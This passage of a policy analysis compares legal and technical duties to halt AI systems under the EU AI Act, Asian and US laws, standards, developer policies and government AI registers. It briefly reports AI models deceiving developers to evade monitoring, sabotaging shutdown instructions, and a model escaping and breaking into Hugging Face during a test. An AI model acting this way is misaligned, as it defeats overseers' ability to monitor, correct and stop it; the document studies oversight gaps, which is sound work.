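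Suppose a caseworker discovers that a software update has made the system refuse every applicant who moved house in the past year. The council suspends use of the system and informs the provider and the authority. The provider must take corrective action and inform the other deployers of it. If the fault counts as a serious incident, the provider must also report it, generally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died and two in the most serious cases.

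Perez criticises this as a chain of notifications. The Act sets the order in which the parties hear about a problem, but it doesn't set the order in which they act or require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. The first council must suspend its own use once it discovers the problem, but it has no say over the eleven other councils, which may go on refusing families until the provider disables the update or contacts them.

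The criticism is largely right, though the Act does require some action. The council has to suspend use of the system, and Article 20 requires the provider to take immediate corrective action if it has reason to think the system breaks the rules. Since this provider runs all twelve installations on its own servers, one competent engineer could stop the refusals everywhere. The gap is more serious when several companies each control a part of the system, as with an agent whose program, model and tools run on different firms' machines.

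The problem is also more serious when another company becomes the provider. If a contractor substantially modifies the benefit system, the contractor legally becomes its provider, although the original supplier may still run the servers. The duty to disable a faulty system would then fall on a company that may be unable to do so. The European Union has since specified that the original supplier must give the new provider documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, technical access for testing, and "other assistance" needed to meet the new provider's obligations. The contractor could argue that this includes shutting down the servers on request, but the text does not make this explicit, and a contract between the two companies would be a safer basis. The Act similarly requires a written agreement between a provider and its component suppliers, but does not specify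 their duties to each other during a halt.

The council must tell refused families that it used a high-risk system. They can ask for an explanation of the system's role and complain to the authority, which must take the complaint into account, but they cannot trigger a halt. Perez thinks this is mostly right for benefits, loans and grades, where a person wants the decision revisited, not the system switched off. But a halt becomes appropriate when errors are systematic, and a series of complaints involving people who have recently moved may be the first sign of such errors.

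### The case for leaving it open

The Act rightly does not prescribe a single way to stop a system, because it covers both insulin pumps and benefit software. Stopping benefit software might only delay a payment, while stopping an insulin pump could endanger a patient. Article 14 therefore ties oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context, and Article 26 lets deployers decide how to organise their own staff. A general instruction can be wrong in a particular case, as it was at Lac-Mégantic, where firefighters followed one and shut the locomotive down.

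Putting one body in charge would also be difficult. Perez acknowledges that a single authority would have to stay in contact with everyone who controls a stop point, put their actions in the right order and check that each had worked. He would instead require those parties to keep the capacity to stop and to use it when ordered.

The other argument is about cost, and lawmakers have been giving it more weight. The European Union justified the 2026 amendments on the grounds that compliance had proved more burdensome than expected. It also dropped a planned compulsory template for post-sale monitoring plans, so that each provider could fit its plan to its own organisation. The Commission will publish a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

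These arguments support freedom to choose how a system stops, but they are much weaker against a duty to record who decides to stop it, who carries out the halt and who confirms it. Britain's bank regulator already expects something similar of trading firms, without prescribing how any kill switch works. The council could comply with an equivalent rule for high-risk AI in an afternoon, and it would remain free to choose any arrangement.

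### New systems, old systems and machines

The starting dates apply in full only to new systems. An older system generally comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after the starting date, although public authorities have a final deadline to comply.

| System | When the high-risk duties begin |
|---|---|
| Benefit system first sold in 2028 | From the start |
| Benefit system in use since 2026, unchanged | 2 August 2030 |
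| Benefit system in use since 2026, significantly redesigned in 2028 | With the redesign |
| Private lender's credit-scoring system in use since 2026, unchanged | Never |
| AI safety component of a medical device first sold in 2029 | From the start |

According to the European Union, the exemption in the fourth line depends on when the first unit of a type and model reached the EU market, so it can also cover units sold later. A lender could buy a credit-scoring product in 2029 that was first sold in the EU in 2026, and neither lender nor provider would have to provide the Article 14 stop or keep the related records, as long as the design had not changed. Software seldom stays unchanged for three years, so many products will probably lose the exemption. But an auditor who finds no oversight documents for a private company's system in 2028 should check when its model first reached the EU market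 before calling this a breach.

The duty to register under Article 49 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendments postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems and Article 49 is in the fifth. But the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in the first section and applies only from December 2027. Until then, the duty seems to cover no systems, which may be why the database contains only test entries.

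The amendments removed most of the Act's direct requirements for AI in machinery, including Article 14, and require the Commission to add corresponding ones to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The maker of a factory robot will therefore find its duties on oversight and stopping in those rules. The Commission may also exempt other products, such as medical devices, from individual requirements where sectoral law gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements.

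### Guidance while the standard is late

The most detailed official advice on oversight records is a non-binding guideline on Article 14 from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor. It grew out of a pilot scheme with companies, and AESIA last revised it on 10 December 2025, before the amendments passed.

The guideline uses terms such as "human in the loop", which the Act does not use. It usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems, even when they handle many cases, because harm to people's rights may be hard to reverse. In one of its two worked examples, which is similar to the council's system, software proposes an amount of aid for each family and an official checks every proposal against the family's circumstances. AESIA is less favourable to a human on the loop, a term it uses in yet another sense, to mean intervention after an automatic action.

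Whichever model the deployer chooses, AESIA says the system must have a mechanism for immediate deactivation, alongside a business continuity plan for restoring the process. This is firmer than Article 14, with its "as appropriate and proportionate". The guideline then lists 32 documents that can help providers and deployers show compliance. Four deal with the loop and the stop:

- The deployer explains which oversight model it uses.
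- The deployer describes the governance procedure that goes with that model.
- The provider describes the mechanisms that make the model possible.
- The provider describes how the deployer can interrupt the system.

A council with all four would have recorded its oversight model and the means of halting the system. It could still have left out who may order a halt, because AESIA does not ask for this separately. The governance procedure is an obvious place to record it. The guideline also recommends that the system record what it proposed and what the responsible person finally did. This would show how often officials depart from the software's proposals.

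AESIA also suggests testing whether overseers notice mistakes. The provider builds in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs in a test environment, such as an amount of aid that does not match a family's income, and the deployer checks whether officials catch them. The mode must stay out of live operation, where its wrong outputs could cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Officials who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual, so a good result shows that they can spot errors but does not establish that they will do so in routine work.

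The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, and on deployers' duties, but sets no deadline for them. By 1 August 2027, the Commission must also issue guidelines on how the Act fits together with product safety law.

For providers, a technical standard would be more useful. Once the EU recognises a European standard for the Act, a provider that follows it can presume it meets the requirements the standard covers. The relevant draft is prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, which AESIA described in December 2025 as under development. In July 2026 the EU cited the late arrival of standards as one of its main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. Without a recognised standard, the benefit system's provider has to work out for itself what counts as a safe state and how quickly the stop button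 should bring the system to one.

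## What do other laws and technical standards ask for?

Few AI laws outside the EU deal with stopping a system. Perez examined forty AI laws, treaties, standards and company policies and found a binding stop requirement in seven: the EU AI Act, two Chinese measures, two South Korean acts, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. The EU act, Vietnam's law and the older South Korean act apply to systems in operation. The other four apply to a service or to one customer's use of a system.

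This survey covers provisions that let someone order an interruption, or that require someone to carry one out or make one possible. Perez excluded measures against a single user, such as suspending someone who keeps entering unlawful material, because the system keeps running for everyone else. He also excluded general penalties, duties that only involve reporting, and laws on older activities that now use AI. For example, he left out Texas's power to suspend the authorisation of an unsafe driverless car because it is in the state's vehicle code.

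The figure of seven in forty depends on what is counted. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots that all address the same problem, and treating them as one entry gives seven in 28. At least ten others are voluntary, so they could not contain a binding requirement. However, two of the seven qualify only because the counting rule is broad. Korea's newer act counts because an order to end a violation might force a company to stop supplying its AI. California's act counts because a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. Revoking that licence has little to do with stopping a dangerous system, and the system keeps running for all the other customers.

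### Who oversees, who writes it down, who may halt

The table compares eight texts and puts the Californian and New York acts in one row. For Vietnam, China and Korea's older act, the second and third columns cover only the articles on halting.

| Text | Must somebody oversee the system? | What must somebody write down? | Who may order a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | No | Nothing | Head of any central government agency |
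| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | Yes, for high-impact AI | Plans for risk, explanation and user protection, with supporting documents | Science minister, after finding a violation |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | No | Serious incidents | The competent state agency |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | No | A report on illegal content | Regulators |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | No | Records of a major security threat | Regulators |
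| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No | Reports of critical safety incidents | Nobody |
| US, AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | No | Incident reports, and confirmation of a halt | Secretary of Homeland Security |

In South Korea, the older act lets the head of any central agency request an "emergency shutdown" when it is necessary to prevent imminent harm to life or body. For example, if an update made a hospital's symptom-assessment chatbot advise patients with chest pain to wait until morning, the agency head could ask the hospital or its supplier to shut it down. The recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the same article, which dates from 2020, does not require anyone to build a shutdown mechanism. The science minister may only publish minimum measures and recommend them, so a supplier that had never built a mechanism might well cite its absence as good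 cause for not complying.

Perez doubts that a power spread across the whole central government, with no dedicated organisation behind it, could handle an emergency. One advantage of spreading the power is that a health minister who hears about the chatbot does not have to persuade another ministry to act. The hospital could prepare by recording who would receive such a request and how that person would check that it was genuine.

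Under Korea's Framework Act on AI, in force since 22 January 2026, if the chatbot counts as "high-impact", its supplier must assign people to manage and oversee it and must keep documents that verify this. The act does not require a way to stop the chatbot. The science minister can order the supplier to cease or correct a violation, but only after an investigation, so this power would do little for a user who has chest pain now. The act mentions emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

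Vietnam's law, in force since 1 March 2026, divides responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, the chatbot's developer and provider must promptly fix, suspend or recall it and notify the authority. The hospital must record and report the incident and help put it right. The competent agency can also require a suspension when necessary, without waiting for the provider to fail. Perez considers this the most complete allocation of stop responsibilities in any national law he surveyed.

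Under the Vietnamese law, systems already running when it took effect have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. In the meantime, the authority can request their suspension if it finds a risk of serious harm. For a newer chatbot, the incident article applies only after a serious incident, so the authority may be able to act earlier against an older one.

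China's 2023 measures have different triggers. In the unofficial translation that Perez reproduces, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Regulators can order the service suspended if the provider refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious. Bad medical advice is not obviously illegal content, so the hospital's chatbot might never trigger the provider's duties.

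The 2026 measures, which took effect on 15 July, cover AI services that interact with people in a human-like way. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop it, and store the relevant records. No other law in force that Perez surveyed specifies what to preserve when a system stops, although investigators may need that material. Providers must also set security requirements in advance for ending a service, and notify users before it ends. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan, even when people's health or lives are harmed, so regulators' power to order the service stopped is probably a greater threat to a large company.

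### American states: reports without a halt

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most powerful models, so a hospital would rarely have duties under either. Developers must report critical safety incidents, which include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. Such deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

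In California, the report goes to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. In New York, it will go to an office within the Department of Financial Services once the revised act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both acts require the developer to inform an authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But neither act gives anyone the power to interrupt the model, and Perez points out that neither specifies what the recipient should do with the report. A report could still lead officials to halt a model under other powers. In June 2026, Amazon's warning about Fable 5 reached officials who then used export controls, a power unrelated to incident reporting.

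Other state laws concern individual cases. From January 2027, people in Colorado who receive an adverse automated decision can request human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The review could lead to an override of the decision but not a halt to the system. Twelve states require companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but none requires the operator to end the conversation. The PAUSE Act, a Californian bill that legislators did not enact, would have required the chatbot to stay silent after a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange and decided what to do.

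### The AI Kill Switch Act

The federal bill H.R. 9917 would create the halt power that the state laws lack. In late November 2026, it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, supporters will have to introduce it again.

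The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. In the sponsor's text of 13 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to require such companies to maintain the means to do four things:

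- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the technology down

The third measure would matter most to ordinary customers. If criminals used a model to attack banks, for example, the company might be able to cut them off without taking the model away from the hospital.

The Secretary could order any of these measures after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would verify this, for instance by inspecting the site. The EU AI Act has no equivalent of this confirmation and verification.

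A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the halt would continue in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, that would count as a refusal, and the company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The Secretary can act only on a covered incident, so the power is narrower than the name "kill switch" suggests. Covered incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. If the hospital's chatbot ran on a covered model, ten patients might have to die from its advice on chest pain before the Secretary could act, unless the fault counted as loss of control. The bill defines loss of control broadly, as a system pursuing a goal its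 developer or operator did not intend, but a chatbot that gives bad advice is not clearly pursuing any goal.

The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast notes that it therefore might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in two days before Lieu introduced the bill.

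Perez also points out that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for returning to service. Fable 5's customers faced the same uncertainty in June. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to state in advance the conditions for a full shutdown, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The federal bill has no such requirement, so a company could maintain all four measures without deciding when to use them.

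### Technical standards

Standards go into more detail on records, but most are voluntary. The best known in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, a set of outcomes that organisations can choose to work towards. Three of them bear directly on an inventory:

- GOVERN 1.6: the organisation has mechanisms to inventory its AI systems and resources them according to its risk priorities.
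- MAP 3.5: it defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight.
- MANAGE 2.4: it has mechanisms, with assigned responsibilities, to supersede, disengage or deactivate systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use.

An organisation that achieved all three outcomes would hold most of the facts an inventory entry needs, but possibly in three different places. None of the outcomes requires the inventory itself to show the oversight model or who may deactivate the system. MANAGE 2.4 also applies only when a system's performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. It may therefore not cover a benefit system that treats some families harshly because its council designed it to refuse anyone with an incomplete form.

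The framework also addresses halt time through one of its outcomes, MEASURE 2.6, which calls for safety metrics that reflect response times when AI systems fail. NIST's *Measure*, part of the accompanying playbook, suggests reporting both time to response and time to repair. An engineer might halt the retailer's refund agent in 25 minutes, for example, but take a week to repair it. NIST is revising the framework and will update the playbook afterwards, so organisations that build their forms around the current numbering may have to change them.

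ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI across an organisation, and companies can be certified against it. Its guidance mentions a rollback plan, support for turning features off, instructions to users on when and how to override the system, and human authority to override its decisions. Perez observes that these are matters to consider, and that none of them requires anyone to be able to stop the system. A certificate is therefore weak evidence that a particular system has a working way to stop it.

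ISO/IEC 42001 also addresses inventories indirectly. NIST's comparison of its own framework with the final draft of the standard matches the framework's inventory outcome to ISO guidance on documenting resources (data, tools, computing and people). A company could document all of these thoroughly without having a single list that shows who may halt each system.

Two more specialised ISO/IEC documents address the subject more directly. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on controllability, covers whether a controller can observe an automated system's state, how control passes from one party to another, what time and resources the transfer takes, and how to test all of this. The time and resources needed for a transfer are the most useful part for an inventory, because a person who takes over from a stopped system needs time to understand what it was doing. ISO/IEC 42105, which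 was still a draft in 2025, is meant to give guidance on human oversight.

*Statement 41* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, "Shut down the AI system", covers retiring a system, though an auditor could mistake it for a requirement about emergency stops. Agencies must keep the system's compliance records, disable the computing resources dedicated to it, and securely decommission or repurpose them, which includes wiping servers and leaving no data in the cloud. In an emergency, wiping the servers could destroy the evidence of what went wrong and prevent a quick restart. Compliance with this statement shows that an agency can retire a system safely, but the agency still needs a separate halt procedure.

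### What the developers promise

A deployer that rents a model also depends on the policies of the model's developer. Perez compared four such policies and found that the three written for the most powerful models cover holding back development or release, but not halting a model already in use.

| Company policy | What the company may hold back or end | Halting a model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Development and deployment "as needed", in two of three scenarios about competitors | No provision |
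| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026) | Deployment, if the remaining risk is unacceptable | No provision |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Deployment or further development, until safeguards are sufficient | No provision |
| Microsoft, Responsible AI Standard (2022) | A system that proves unfit for its purpose, as one of three options | Developers describe how to turn features off and how long it takes |

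Microsoft's standard is the oldest of the four and the most useful for an inventory. It covers AI systems generally, and developers must state how long a rollback or feature shutoff takes to reach every place the system runs. This delay is the execution part of halt time. Under the standard, overseers should also understand when and how to interrupt the system, but developers do not have to build a way to interrupt it.

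The three other companies can take a model offline, as Anthropic did within hours in June 2026, but their policies do not specify when they would do so on their own initiative. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on safeguards before release, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The same groups could decide on a withdrawal, but they would need a faster procedure for a fault that emerges at night.

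OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to defining a trigger. OpenAI wrote it to comply with laws including SB 53, and it also serves as a public summary under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. For each model covered, OpenAI records why it considers the risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. In the section on incidents, OpenAI promises that response teams will "mitigate and contain" them, but does not list withdrawing the model among the steps. Companies that sign the EU code explicitly commit to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable, though each company makes that judgement itself.

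OpenAI's halts in August 2026 involved models that no customer was using. The company reported that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability. According to Perez, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, while development continued. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI later paused some training for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped during the Hugging Face test, so a quick stop would have helped little until somebody noticed the escape.

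OpenAI has since said it can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). This figure excludes any time before the order, so it is only part of a halt time. It also applies to research jobs, so a hospital whose chatbot runs on a released OpenAI model cannot enter 35 seconds as its own halt time.

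## What do government AI registers record in practice?

Few laws require a record of who may stop an AI system, but several governments publish records of the AI systems they use. These records show what officials write about oversight when they have to fill in a form. The largest collection is the US federal inventory, which listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025.

### The American duty and its exceptions

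In 2020, the first Trump administration ordered federal agencies to keep inventories of their AI use cases, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, sets the detailed rules. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), better known as memorandum M-25-21, requires each agency to list its AI use cases at least once a year, send the list to OMB and post a public version.

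The duty has several exceptions:

- The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies submit no inventory.
- Other agencies leave out AI that forms part of a national security system.
- Basic and applied research is exempt, unless the agency is developing the AI for its own use, has agreed to put it into operation, or already uses it to influence decisions about individuals.
- Twenty common office uses, such as transcribing meetings or drafting documents, need only a collective entry, provided they are not high-impact.

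An agency may also keep an entry out of the public version where the law allows, but not merely to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

The "high-impact" label matters most for oversight. It applies when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health, safety or access to government services. For these uses, agencies must follow minimum practices, including testing, monitoring, operator training and suitable human oversight. They had until 3 April 2026 to do so, and must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not meet these requirements. The memorandum also requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that performs poorly, but OMB does not collect the plan in the inventory.

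Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are small, short and certified by the agency's Chief AI Officer. The officer may also waive a practice for a particular system after concluding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must recertify the waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it.

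Waivers seem to be rare so far. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the Department of Energy was one of the few agencies using one. It had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The review was not compulsory, because the department had labelled the tool "not high-impact".

### Nine questions about high-impact systems

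OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* lists every field in the inventory. Most describe the use case: its name, purpose, outputs, supplier, data and stage of development. Agencies answer nine further questions only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed:

1. Has the agency tested the AI before deployment?
2. Has it completed an impact assessment?
3. What are the potential impacts, and how did the agency identify them?
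4. Has anyone reviewed the use case independently?
5. Is there a process for monitoring adverse impacts?
6. Do operators receive sufficient and periodic training?
7. Is there "an appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm"?
8. Can affected people appeal?
9. How has the agency consulted users and the public?

The form has no field for the oversight model or for who can halt the system. The only contact detail is an email address, which agencies may replace with a general inquiries address in the public version.

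The fail-safe question comes closest to covering how a system can be stopped, but it is multiple choice, so a "yes" gives little detail about the fail-safe. For a telephone voicebot, "yes" could mean either that a caller can be transferred to a human agent while the bot keeps taking other calls, or that a switch can take the whole service offline.

OMB asks agencies about the fail-safe but not about human oversight, even though the same paragraph of M-25-21 requires oversight without qualification and a fail-safe only "when practicable".

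The previous year's form was better on this point. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) covered "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, the categories that "high-impact" replaced. It asked whether the AI could take a significant decision or action "without direct human involvement". An accurate "no" would have meant that a person was in the loop, but a "yes" could have meant either that a person was watching the system (a human on the loop) or that it had no supervision at all.

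The 2024 form also covered whether people could opt out in favour of a human, and whether there was a "fallback and escalation process". That process was for people contesting an outcome, not for staff trying to halt a faulty system. FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* noted that OMB removed the questions about human involvement and opting out for 2025. OMB also added the questions on fail-safes and operator training that year, but neither form included a question about who could order a halt.

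### What agencies answered

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* reports 3,611 use cases, 445 of them high-impact. It also reports a 105 percent increase on 2024, but this is based on an early 2024 count of 1,757. OMB later updated that count to 2,133, which makes the increase 69 percent. Some of that growth came from better reporting. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA went from 18 use cases to 425, mainly because it began listing research projects it had previously left out.

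Sources disagree about how many agencies took part. Government Executive counted 56 "submitting agencies", while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 41 (13 large, 17 midsize and 11 small). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilt the inventory from OMB's data file, also counted 41, which is the better figure for agencies with individual entries. Government Executive does not explain its higher count, but it may include bodies that reported only common office uses.

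AI Analytics also sorted the answers on safeguards, which agencies had given in their own wording, into a few categories. For the 445 high-impact uses, four of the results were:

| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

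Agencies answered the fail-safe question for 128 of the 445 high-impact uses and reported an established fail-safe for 37, which is 29 percent of the uses with answers and 8 percent of all high-impact uses. Only deployed uses had to answer, so many of the 317 blanks may be legitimate. Because AI Analytics did not separate deployed uses from pilots and projects in development, neither percentage is the share of running systems that have a fail-safe.

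Brookings counted only deployed high-impact uses and found that more than 85 percent lacked some required information about risk. An entry with eight good answers and one blank would count toward that figure, so it doesn't show how many agencies skipped the fail-safe question. Systems still in development can't be the only source of the blanks, because the count excluded them.

AI Analytics says "seven in ten agencies" left answers blank, but its table counts systems. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) alone reported 215 of the 445 systems, so a few large agencies could account for most of the missing answers. AI Analytics also labels the fail-safe row "human failsafe", but OMB's question does not mention a human, so some of the 37 may be automatic cut-offs.

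The 81 fail-safes listed as "in progress" are harder to excuse if the systems were already running, because since April 2026 a deployed high-impact system without a required safeguard should have either had a waiver or been halted. The agencies reported these answers themselves, and nobody has checked all 37 fail-safes they described as established.

### How the April deadline changed the entries

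The deadline prompted some agencies to complete their entries. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around that time. The VA had filled in all nine fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that assist with colonoscopies and breast exams, and had moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had "paused or discontinued" any use that did not meet the standards. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory still listed the monitoring protocols as in progress and the independent review as incomplete.

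Other agencies reclassified some uses as not high-impact, which exempted those uses from the requirements. The Department of Energy did this for two deployed uses of Microsoft's Copilot, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. These decisions may well have been right, since a tool that helps staff write emails is seldom the principal basis for a decision. Even so, an agency that reclassifies a use no longer has to answer the nine questions about it.

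The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) updated its inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had filled in most of the missing safeguards but deleted others:

- Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers and erased the safeguard answers it had already given. It offered no justification.
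- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate tool from deployed back to pilot and removed its safeguard answers, all of which had read "in progress". DHS had previously said that the tool became operational in September 2025.
- ICE listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as deployed since June 2025. The earlier inventory, published in January 2026, had shown it as still in development.

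The last of these is the most serious for anyone who uses the inventory to find running systems, because a high-impact tool had been running for about a year before the public record listed it as in use.

ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which had been in use since February 2019. It rated from one to five how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. FedScoop's account of the update gives no reason for the retirement, and Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, could only guess that the tool had not worked as intended. A reader cannot tell who made the decision or whether it followed a fault.

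OMB's form offers four stages: pre-deployment, pilot, deployed and retired. Like the EU database, the form has no option for a temporarily suspended system. An agency that halted a faulty tool for a month would have to list it as deployed or retired, neither of which would accurately describe its status.

### When human oversight removes a system from view

In both years' inventories, agencies decide which of their own uses are risky, but the test has become narrower. In 2024, agencies had to answer the extra questions if the AI controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome. Now they have to answer them only if its output is a principal basis for the decision. The share of uses flagged as risky fell from 16.5 percent to 12.3 percent, although the number rose from 351 to 445.

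Brookings matched just over 1,000 use cases across the two years by agency and name. It could not match the rest reliably because some agencies do not keep consistent identifiers. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses gained the label.

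Another 110 uses are in a new category for AI that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact but the agency has determined is not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the "principal basis" test may confuse some officials and give others a loophole. High-impact AI is usually part of a process that also involves people, and it can be hard to tell whether the software or the official is the main basis for the result. Friedler thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all.

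An agency can use the presence of human oversight as a reason to record less about it. Suppose software flags benefit claims as suspicious and an official decides each one. The agency may reason that the official's judgement is the principal basis for the decision, label the use "not high-impact" and skip the nine questions. The entry then need not describe how the official works, how many claims they review in an hour or how often they disagree with the software. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so the official's involvement should not by itself determine the label.

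*SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Small Business Administration's inspector general found a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans that was missing from the agency's AI inventory. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact. Managers disagreed, even though the model might flag people's loans as fraudulent. The agency had no process for deciding which uses are high-impact, but has since accepted a recommendation to create one.

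### Entries that are missing, merged or half empty

The SBA published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, and its first, in March 2026, had seven entries.

Incomplete inventories have been common from the start. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined the AI uses that 20 agencies reported for fiscal year 2022. It found incomplete or inaccurate data at 15 of them, and two had listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

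The most detailed review of a single inventory is the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) March 2026 audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. GAO found that 62 entries in the IRS's June 2025 inventory had at least one quality problem. More than a quarter of all entries did not state an expected benefit. Nearly a tenth did not give the system's status or stage, so an auditor could not have told from those entries whether there was a running system to stop.

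Some entries covered more than one use. The IRS built a model to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units later adopted it to select returns for ordinary audits, but all three uses shared one entry. The IRS argued that the uses had a similar goal, while GAO wanted separate entries because each use could have its own risks and starting date. GAO has the better argument on oversight, since three units are likely to have three different supervisors.

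The inventory left out other systems altogether, including the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities. IRS officials said they had not known that the company was using AI. The criminal investigation unit also omitted several tools that gather information online. Its officials found the rules on commercial products unclear and worried about revealing their methods. GAO suggested listing such tools in general terms and keeping the sensitive details in a separate inventory.

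Staff shortages explain part of this. The IRS team responsible for AI governance lost more than three-quarters of its staff in 2025 and suspended its quality reviews. It then accepted entries with only a name, a contact and a business unit, because it preferred a partial record to none. An auditor can at least follow up on a bare entry, so the choice is defensible for a small team, but such an entry is of little use in an emergency.

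In a report quoted in FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*, the Department of Agriculture's inspector general warned of a "false sense of security" from inventories that depend on staff reporting their own systems once a year, and recommended continuous updates. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* that the Justice Department's inventory made it extremely hard to tell "who's conducting the oversight".

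### Britain: a description in free text

British public bodies publish fewer but more detailed entries. They use a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which became compulsory for central government departments in 2024. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly.

The template has a free-text field called "Human decisions and review", along with fields for staff training, appeals and a "senior responsible owner". No American entry has to contain this much. The senior responsible owner need not be the person who is allowed to halt the tool.

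A Food Standards Agency record describes a tool that predicts which food businesses are likely to have poor hygiene. Local councils can use the predictions to decide where to send inspectors first. The council still chooses which premises to visit, and the hygiene rating depends on what the inspector finds. A restaurant owner can therefore learn from the record that no algorithm sets the rating. The template does not require the agency to say who would withdraw the predictions if they began leading councils to inspect the wrong places.

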